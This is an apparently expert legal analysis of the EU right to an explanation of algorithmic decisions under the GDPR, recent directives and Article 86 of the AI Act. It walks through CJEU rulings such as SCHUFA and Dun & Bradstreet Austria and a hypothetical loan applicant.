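In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a February 2026 reply that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. The Court has not decided this point, as the Ombudsman noted that April in the letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness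 and accountability*. People can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but they may have to pay for a copy. The German standards body, DIN, sells the draft on human oversight from 105.20 euros, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The evidence on who takes part in JTC 21 is weak. In spring 2025, 146 of its 195 eligible participants answered a survey. The Commission cites the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The trade unions warn in their newsletter that the sample may not be representative. The "independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check this while affiliations stay secret.

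Counting experts is also a poor way to measure influence, because the national bodies hold the votes. In slides published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation explains that it does not have 34 experts, one for each member country. It describes its right to submit a formal opinion as "nice to have", but with "limited teeth". EU grants help such groups take part. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of 1.37 million euros a year and the trade union confederation 366,000 euros, but the money must cover their work on every kind of standard, not only AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and an organisation for small businesses leads the group on risk and quality management.

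### The case for leaving it to standards bodies

A standard can become the normal measure of transparency even though, as defenders of the system point out, it is voluntary. The software company can ignore prEN 18229 and show in some other way that it complies with Article 13. But it would lose the presumption of conformity, and a bank choosing between two products would probably prefer the one with the presumption.

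They also argue that standards need technical expertise, much of which is in industry. The Commission rejected applying its rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because those rules ban conflicts of interest, which would exclude companies that sell AI. This is a good reason to let the companies take part, particularly in writing tests of accuracy or cybersecurity, but not to hide who employs the experts. The Commission also cites the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. That may justify keeping drafts confidential, but publishing a list of employers would hardly reduce sales.

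The best defence of the standards process is that the Commission has the final say. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for Article 17, because that standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's. After a fourteen-month inquiry, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and called the Commission's review meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

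The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law. But technical content and legal compliance are hard to separate for transparency, because the seemingly technical choice between the user test and the reasons clause determines whether a loan officer sees any reasons for a score. The Commission could reject a weak standard and write common specifications under Article 41. In February 2026 it was not planning to, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

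### If the standard comes too late

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the amending regulation, would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The adopted version sets fixed dates instead, so Article 13 will apply to new credit-scoring systems from December 2027 even if part 2 of prEN 18229 is unfinished.

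In the same proposal, the Commission promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements and separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published either set. The drafts it has issued, on classification and on the fundamental rights impact assessment, do not settle what Article 13 requires.

Guidelines could state whether a loan officer needs reasons for each score, and the Commission would be publicly accountable for that choice, but the guidelines would not give the software company a presumption of conformity. Without guidelines or a standard, the company will probably choose the cheaper interpretation, that a good manual is enough, and wait to see whether the financial supervisor accepts it.

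## What explanation does data protection law give a person judged by an algorithm?

Anna can already ask her bank for reasons, without waiting for standards or guidelines. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and it applies whether or not a scoring model counts as AI or as high-risk. It places its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. For Anna's application, that is the bank.

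### What the GDPR's text says

Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people without being asked. Article 13 covers data the controller collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere, such as from a credit register. Under Article 15, anyone can ask a controller whether it holds data about them, get a copy, and receive further information. The controller normally has a month to answer.

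All three articles require a controller that makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

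The word "explanation" appears in none of these articles, but recital 71 says that safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are not legally binding on their own, so lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

### The dispute of 2017

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR required only a general explanation of how a system works, not an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, a bank that refused Anna a loan would have to tell her that its model considers income, debts and payment history, but not which of these led to her refusal.

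One argument that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation is that Article 22 lists three safeguards, and an explanation is not one of them. In 2014 the European Parliament voted to put such a right in the article, but the final text mentions it only in a recital, which suggests that the negotiators did not want it to be legally binding.

They also relied on timing. A controller must give the information in Article 13 when it collects the data, before it has made any decision, so that information cannot include the reasons for a decision. Article 15 uses the same words, so it should have the same meaning. "Envisaged consequences" also refers to what a system may do, rather than what it did.

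Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It must also be useful to them, at least for contesting the decision. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. A model like Anna's always returns the same score for the same data, so a full account of the model, together with her data, would also explain her score.

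The argument from timing is strong for Article 13 but weak for Article 15, because people can request access after a decision as well as before. The negotiators declined to write an express right to explanation into Article 22, but that does not rule out an implied one in the words they kept in Article 15. But Selbst and Powles's point about separating system and decision helps less in practice than in theory, since someone who can recompute Anna's score may still not understand it.

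### When a score is itself a decision

Both sides accepted that the phrase about logic was tied to Article 22, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Credit agencies could easily avoid Article 22 because they calculate scores but leave the decision to the lender. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency in the case.

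A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

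If SCHUFA's argument was right, nobody owed OQ an explanation, because the agency had made no decision and the lender, which had, generally could not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to close it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is already an automated decision under Article 22.

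The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never object. An agency whose scores play this role must qualify for one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

The result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score that lenders treat as one consideration among many might not count as a decision.

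Anna's case differs from OQ's because the bank runs the scoring model itself, so no outside agency holds the information she needs. The CJEU's reasoning probably still applies, because a score that officers almost always follow determines the outcome just as much when the bank calculates it. Suppose the model marked 1,000 applicants as poor risks last year. If the officers approved only 15 of them, the score was almost certainly the decision. If they approved 300, the bank could argue that its officers decide and that Anna therefore has no right under Article 15 to information about the model's logic. The CJEU did not set a threshold, and applicants do not know their bank's figures.

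This has an odd consequence. The more seriously a bank's officers review the scores, the weaker an applicant's claim to have the score explained.

### The contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned how much a controller must explain once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a woman in Austria, identified as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy enough.

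CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had reached her score.

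That decision became final, but the agency sent CK no more information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK then sued the city.

The administrative court in Vienna also thought there were clear signs that the information the agency had sent CK was false. That information, which included a score, showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

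The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that the agency had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had given CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same number of points for age.

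The agency would also have to give CK a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether the information must enable people to challenge a decision "in a real, profound and promising way". It also asked whether CK had to be able to verify what the agency told her, and what should happen if verification required other people's data or a trade secret. The last question concerned an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret.

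### What the Court required

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

The CJEU interpreted the GDPR phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" partly by comparing translations. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information has to be useful, relevant and important as well as understandable. They took the terms "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish translations of "logic".

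The CJEU gave more weight to the purpose of the right. It said that Article 15 serves mainly, in this context, to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Citing recital 71, the court concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

This is essentially Selbst and Powles's argument, and it is hard to reconcile with how Wachter and her co-authors read Article 15. Their warning that the right is narrow in scope has held up better, because the ruling applies only to automated decisions as defined in Article 22.

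The CJEU also said that a controller cannot just send a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describe every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's formula would therefore not have satisfied the GDPR on its own. But a controller cannot refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used.

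The CJEU suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three sceptics of 2017, proposed it later that year with Chris Russell as a way for controllers to explain decisions without revealing how a model works. The CJEU did not make it compulsory, and left the Vienna court to judge whether such an explanation would be transparent and intelligible enough.

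The ruling gives people less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but the ordinary right of access lets people check only the data about them, including the credit profile the agency really used. It does not let them check whether the model treated that data as the controller claims. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the favourable score she received did not fit the refusal. She would probably have believed a false explanation that matched the refusal.

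### Who weighs trade secrets

Both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more because of trade secrets. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not adversely affect trade secrets or software copyright, but protecting these should not lead a controller to refuse all information.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU requires this decision to be made case by case, so it did not allow the Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which reduces the risk to the company.

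This procedure protects people from companies that simply assert secrecy, but it can be slow. CK had a final judgment in 2019 and was still waiting in 2025 to learn what she was entitled to. The Vienna court also asked the CJEU what minimum information she should receive if the judges saw more than she did, but the CJEU did not provide a list.

In ordinary cases, the conflict between explaining a decision and protecting trade secrets may be smaller than companies suggest. Companies mainly want to protect the formula and the weights, and a person who needs a concise explanation usually has little use for either. A lender can tell applicants that they would have been approved if they had not defaulted on a particular debt, while revealing very little about its model.

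### Two answers to Anna

Suppose that the bank's officers almost always follow the model, so Article 22 applies, and that Anna asks for an explanation under Article 15. The bank might reply:

> We assessed your application with a recognised statistical method. It took account of your income, debts, payment history and other data, and gave appropriate weight to each. The result did not meet our requirements. The details of the calculation are a trade secret of our supplier.

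This answer would fail. It names kinds of data but not the data themselves, and the bank hides its use of the postcode under "other data". "Appropriate weight" is no more informative than the "equal weighting" in CK's case. The bank also relies on a trade secret without having submitted anything to an authority or a court. Attaching the code for all the decision trees would not help.

An answer like this one would probably pass:

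> Our scoring model estimated a 22 per cent risk that you would default on the loan, and we normally refuse applications above 15 per cent. The model used your income, your card debts, the age of your oldest account, your postcode, and a default of 1,900 euros that a furniture retailer reported in March 2024. We enclose a copy of these data. The default raised the estimate most. We would have approved the loan if you had not had that default (an estimate of 11 per cent) or if you had owed 2,000 euros less on your cards (14 per cent). You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, give us your view and contest it.

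Anna learns which data the bank used, how they led to the result and what would have changed it. Since the estimate would have been 11 per cent without the stranger's default, she knows that correcting the entry should be enough.

If the bank had chosen a comparison that mentioned only the card debt, its letter could have been accurate, and Anna might still have spent a year paying off 2,000 euros because of a stranger's default. The CJEU did not say which changes a controller must describe. A court could still object to that shorter letter, because Anna would not have learned from it which of her data the bank had used.

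According to its instructions, the scoring model does not give reasons for individual scores. That may be acceptable under Article 13 of the AI Act, but the GDPR still requires the bank to explain the score. The bank could find the figures in the letter by changing one fact and running the model again, without access to the decision trees.

To find out whether the model disadvantages people from her district, Anna would still need other applicants' results, like the list of scores the expert in Vienna wanted. Because those are other people's data, a bank that objected to releasing them would have to submit them to the authority or the court, which would decide how much Anna could see.

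If the officers really decide for themselves, Article 15 does not require the bank to send Anna the second letter. The bank must still give her a copy of her data on request, including the entry from the furniture retailer. She can therefore find the most important error in her case without a right to an explanation, provided she reads the whole file and recognises that the entry is wrong.

### What national authorities and courts have done since

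In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros. Its software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit, and the company had not given adequate reasons to those who asked. Two months later, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in the case of OQ, who had first complained in October 2018. The court held that SCHUFA had to explain her score more precisely.

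SCHUFA has also announced a simpler score, based on twelve criteria, that consumers can calculate themselves by adding up points. This goes further than the CJEU required, because it replaces the existing model with one that people can follow without an explanation.

### New rights for borrowers and platform workers

Two recent directives give people a right to an explanation even if a human took part in the decision. Unlike a regulation, a directive has to be turned into national law by each Member State. If a state is late, people normally can't rely on the directive in court against a private company.

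Member States have had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. Article 18 gives borrowers rights whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The word "solely" is absent, so Anna would not have to prove that the loan officer merely followed the score. She could ask the bank for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She could also give her view and ask for a review of the assessment and the refusal.

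The bank must tell applicants about these rights. When it refuses a loan, it must tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, mention that the assessment involved automated processing. If it refuses because of an entry in a credit database, it must also identify the database and the categories of data it considered. A refusal letter with no reasons, like the one Anna received, would no longer be enough for a new application. But the bank could comply by giving the category as "payment defaults", and Anna would have to ask for the explanation to learn that the default came from a furniture retailer.

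The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers people such as couriers and drivers who get their work through an app. Member States had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must explain, orally or in writing, any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, they must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

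These deadlines make the platform directive stricter than the GDPR, under which the courier would have to request the information and might wait a month. The platform directive is less precise about what the explanation must contain. Neither directive defines a good explanation, so courts will probably look to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* for guidance.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate Digital Omnibus on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity. It wanted to rephrase the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a rule on when controllers may make them, and to clarify the exception for contracts. A bank can use this exception only if automating the decision is "necessary" for the contract, which is hard to argue if an officer could have made the decision.

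The member states were cautious. The digital rights organisation EDRi welcomed their first compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A draft negotiating position from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still addresses the contract exception in a recital, which would let a controller fully automate a decision even though a human could also have made it. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the same month, does not include Article 22 in its list of GDPR simplifications. The list does include new criteria for when a controller may treat a request as excessive, which could affect anyone who seeks an explanation through an access request.

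The member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin once Parliament has settled its own position. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. For now, the text of Article 22 is the same as when the CJEU interpreted it.

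If the June recital became law, Anna's bank could more easily take the loan officer out of the process. Anna would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the refusal, and the bank could no longer avoid explaining her score under Article 15 by arguing that an officer had made the decision.

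## What does the AI Act's right to explanation add?

If a loan officer really decides on Anna's application, the GDPR does not require the bank to explain how its model scored her. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It is doubtful that anyone can use this right yet, but the examples below assume at first that it applies.

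### How the right entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to an explanation. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an essay from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent many wrong decisions, and relied on transparency and traceability to help people obtain redress for the rest. The European Parliament added an individual right to its negotiating position. The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it had successfully called for such a right.

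Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare Parliament's version of the right with the final one in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a study for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection. Negotiators dropped Parliament's wording that would have extended the right to every high-risk system and to decisions that harmed a person's "socio-economic well-being". They also dropped its requirement that deployers disclose the main parameters of the decision and the related input data, and its provision that the right apply independently of the GDPR.

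### Who can ask, and whom

The right belongs to "any affected person", and the Act does not specify whether that includes companies. Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to assume that it does, and give the example of a small firm that cannot get a loan it needs to survive. The example is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the Annex III entry on credit scoring covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a system that scores only firms is not high-risk. Whether companies are covered matters more for entries without that limit, such as the one on justice.

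The person asks the deployer for the explanation, so Anna would write to her bank, not the software company. It is less clear whom to ask when one company runs the system and another decides, as when a credit agency sells a score to a mobile phone operator. Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer", but here the agency is the deployer and the operator takes the decision. Hospes and colleagues think the customer could probably ask the agency, because the CJEU held in *SCHUFA* that a score can itself be a decision. If the court did not extend that reasoning to the AI Act, neither company would owe the customer an explanation under Article 86.

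### Which systems and decisions count

Article 86 applies only to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient could not use it to ask about the AI in a surgical robot, because that AI is high-risk due to the product it belongs to, not because it is listed in Annex III. Article 86 also doesn't cover systems that qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, and AlgoSoc warns that some may claim the exemption wrongly and so deprive people of an explanation.

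For the AI Act's right to apply, the deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. If officers at Anna's bank often overrule the score, the GDPR right may not apply, but the officers still base their decisions on the score.

Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, while Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. Some commentators conclude that the article does not cover decisions that a system only helped to prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot override an article, and that it is enough for the output to have played more than a subordinate role in the decision. That is the more natural reading of the article, but a court could treat "mainly" as clarifying "on the basis of" rather than contradicting it. A bank could then avoid the duty to explain a decision by showing that its officers gave more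 weight to other factors.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must see it as harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Commentators disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough. The deletion of "socio-economic well-being" suggests it is not, though Hospes and colleagues point out that another recital lists economic harm among the harms AI can cause.

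Anna has stronger arguments for an explanation than the loss of the loan. A default wrongly recorded in her file affects her right to data protection, and a model that penalises her postcode may discriminate against her. She cannot prove either before she sees an explanation, but a plausible concern should be enough, because Article 86 refers to effects that people "consider" adverse, which makes her own view relevant.

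### What the deployer must explain

Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the role of the system in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

To explain the system's role, according to Hospes and colleagues, a deployer should describe when it used the system and for what purpose, how much of the decision the output determined, how far a person could depart from it, and whether anyone did. Anna's bank might write:

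> The model scored your application before an officer read it. The officer could override the score, but did not, because the default in the credit register seemed to confirm it.

Anna would learn from this that the false default had misled the officer as well as the model. The bank could leave that out of an explanation that covered only the model's logic.

The "main elements" are more contentious. Hospes and colleagues include the factors that led to the decision, the data behind them and the weight each one had. They report that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker does not think deployers generally have to say which inputs influenced the output most, unless these count as main elements of the decision. In lending, the most influential inputs usually would count. If a default raised Anna's estimated risk from 11 to 22 per cent, it would seem to be the most important element of the refusal.

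The negotiators deleted "related input data", which could mean that deployers may leave the data out of an explanation. Hospes and colleagues disagree because recital 171 says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which they can seldom do without knowing the data. Anna, for example, could not spot the false default without them. But a recital cannot restore a duty that the legislature removed, so deployers would have to disclose the data only if a court found that they are a main element of the decision. A court could find this more easily for the default than for an input that hardly changed the score.

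Article 86 doesn't specify a deadline, form or fee for the explanation. Hospes and colleagues recommend adopting the GDPR's rules, under which a response to a request is normally free and due within a month. They also suggest requiring deployers to explain more when the harm is more serious.

### How it compares with the GDPR

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An automated decision using personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of an Annex III system (except critical infrastructure), with such effects and an impact the person considers adverse |
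| Human involvement | Rules the right out, unless the automated output plays a determining role | Does not rule the right out |
| Addressee | Controller | Deployer |
| Content | The logic involved, the significance and the envisaged consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Exceptions | Restrictions in EU or national law; an authority or court weighs trade secrets and other people's data | Restrictions in EU or national law; no right to the extent that other EU law already provides it |
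| Enforcement | Data protection authorities and courts; fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover; a right to compensation | Market surveillance authorities and courts; penalties mostly left to national law; no compensation rule of its own |

Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not otherwise provide the right. BEUC thinks Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR already entitles someone to an explanation. Hospes and colleagues think both rights can apply to the same decision because they differ in content. They cite Metikos and Ausloos, who also describe Article 86 as an additional right. The drafting history weakens their argument, since the negotiators replaced a clause that made the right independent of the GDPR with one that makes it subsidiary.

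The words "to the extent that" allow a middle position. If the bank's officers always follow the score, the GDPR requires the bank to explain the score's logic, and Article 86 adds only what the GDPR leaves out, such as an explanation of what the officer did with the score.

AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 adds little, because *SCHUFA* extended the GDPR right to some decisions in which a person takes part. But in *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) call Article 86 a "full-fledged" right to explanation, whereas they think the GDPR mainly gives people rights to information. That contrast has become less convincing since the CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

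As a borrower, Anna gains even less from Article 86 than this debate suggests. The new Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to an explanation even if an officer made the decision. Because the directive is also EU law, Article 86 adds little in consumer lending.

### A case that only Article 86 reaches

Suppose Anna applies for a job as a payroll clerk. Software gives each of the 200 applicants a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads every application with the score beside it and invites 12 people, including 4 with below-average scores. Anna, who scored 38, is rejected.

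The recruiter made a real choice, so the score probably did not play the determining role that the GDPR right requires. Anna can get a copy of her data, but not an explanation of how the software used them. She was not applying for credit or for work through a platform, so neither of the two recent directives helps her. Under Article 86, the company would have to tell her that the recruiter saw the score first, how the recruiter used it, and the main reasons for the rejection. If one reason was a two-year employment gap that she had spent on parental leave, she would have grounds to suspect discrimination.

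The company could still argue that the score hardly mattered. The recruiter's notes and the system's logs might help a court judge that, but Anna would not normally have them.

AlgoSoc gives two other kinds of case. In the first, a public agency uses software to select people for officials to investigate for fraud. Article 86 might apply, but if the officials cut someone's benefits because of evidence they found themselves, the agency could say it did not base the decision on the software's output. In the second, a decision is made without personal data, for instance from anonymised location data, so the GDPR does not apply. Such decisions are probably rare, because a decision about one person nearly always uses data about that person.

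Cases like the recruiter's should become more common if the human oversight required by the AI Act works, because fewer decisions will then count as solely automated under the GDPR and more people will need Article 86 to get an explanation. This is the best reply to the argument that Article 86 adds little.

### When does the right begin?

The compliance company Holistic AI reproduces the amended timetable in *Article 113*. The Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, is not among the exceptions.

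On a literal reading, people have therefore had the right to explanation since August 2026. The legislature could also have postponed Article 86 when it rewrote the timetable in July. The Omnibus recital on the delay refers only to obligations in the three sections of Chapter III. The uses listed in Annex III are also specific enough for a bank to recognise its credit-scoring model among them.

On the opposing reading, Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027, because it applies only to a "high-risk AI system" and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. The literal reading also has the odd result that a deployer might have to explain decisions made with a minor tool today but not in 2028, because the exemption in Article 6(3) is not yet available.

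The Commission does not appear to have taken a position on when the right to explanation starts to apply. Its online copy, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, does not mark the article as amended and gives no starting date. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the date as 2 August 2026, but the classification rules were then due to start on the same day.

The dispute probably matters less than the exemption for systems already on the market. Article 111(2) exempts their operators from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III. Deployers are operators, so the exemption appears to cover their duty to explain decisions. If the cut-off date for existing systems is 2 December 2027, every system in use today is exempt, and nobody can yet rely on Article 86, whichever reading is correct.

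The cut-off date is not entirely clear. Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but different parts of that chapter apply from different dates. A recital refers to the date on which "the relevant provisions" apply, which suggests December 2027.

If the logistics company bought its recruitment software in 2026 and the design never changed significantly, Anna would still have no right to an explanation under Article 86 in 2035. But someone rejected by a public authority would have that right by August 2030.

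### What happens if the deployer refuses

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover for breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26, but not for breaches of Article 86. A company could therefore face such a fine for failing to tell Anna about its recruitment software, but not for telling her and then refusing to explain the decision.

Under Article 99(1), which the Omnibus reworded, Member States must lay down penalties and other enforcement measures for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators". A refusal to explain must therefore have some consequence, though national law decides what it is, and these measures can include warnings. Hospes and colleagues infer from Article 99 that the Act does not penalise every breach, which is correct only for the fines set at EU level.

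Systems that the AI Office supervises directly are an exception. For example, a company that screened job applicants with a tool built on its own general-purpose model might be fined up to the EU ceiling for refusing to give an explanation.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not give people a right to compensation. Hospes and colleagues suggest that Article 86 might count as a protective law under Austrian civil law, so that someone harmed by a breach could claim damages. Anna would still have to show that the missing explanation caused her a loss, which would be difficult if the company could prove it would have rejected her anyway.

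She could also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, if her country has one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of Member States had told the Commission which authority was their main contact by summer 2026, a year after the deadline for designating authorities.

BEUC wants EU guidelines to connect the right to explanation with the right to complain. Consumers would first ask for an explanation, then complain if it suggested a breach of the Act. Deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked. If they thought no explanation was due, they would have to give reasons within a short, fixed time. If guidelines proved insufficient, BEUC would consider a change in the law.

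A deadline for refusals would be useful, because Article 86 has none. But guidelines cannot turn a right "to obtain" an explanation into a duty to send one to everybody, so such a duty would probably need legislation. BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation, but the main elements of one decision seldom show either.

BEUC makes a stronger argument by quoting the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who holds that other legal rights often determine what transparency must include. For example, people need to see errors to use a right to correct them, and need to see the factors in a decision to use a right against discrimination. On this approach, a deployer would have to consider what the applicant could do with an explanation, rather than choose the one that is easiest to give.

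### The first references to the Court of Justice

Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria made the first requests for an interpretation of Article 86, in two disputes that fit the article poorly.

In the first dispute, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In November 2024 the Bulgarian court referred 17 questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). It asked whether consumers are entitled to know which algorithm calculates their invoices, and whether a court may demand the source code. It also asked whether a company that runs such a system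 must involve lawyers or senior court officials of "high moral and ethical standards".

Article 86 would probably not have helped the customer even if it had applied at the time. Annex III does not list calculating phone bills among its uses, and a program that multiplies minutes by a fixed tariff is unlikely to be an AI system.

The same court sent a second request in the dispute in July 2025. On 18 December 2025 the CJEU declared it manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). A national court must explain why it needs an answer and how the EU rules relate to the relevant national law. Because the request was inadmissible, the CJEU did not interpret Article 86. It does not appear to have answered the 17 questions in the first request either.

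The other dispute, C-245/25, is between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. A court expert used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asked whether such software is high-risk. It also asked whether the right to an explanation is satisfied if the expert checks the result against professional experience, or whether the expert must account for every calculation.

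EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* points out that Annex III covers systems intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority, and that a court-appointed expert is not such an authority. But if the judge relies heavily on the simulation, the risk of an opaque error is much the same whoever runs the software. Even if the software were high-risk, Article 86 would raise further problems, because both parties are companies and the judge who decides the case is not the person who used the software.

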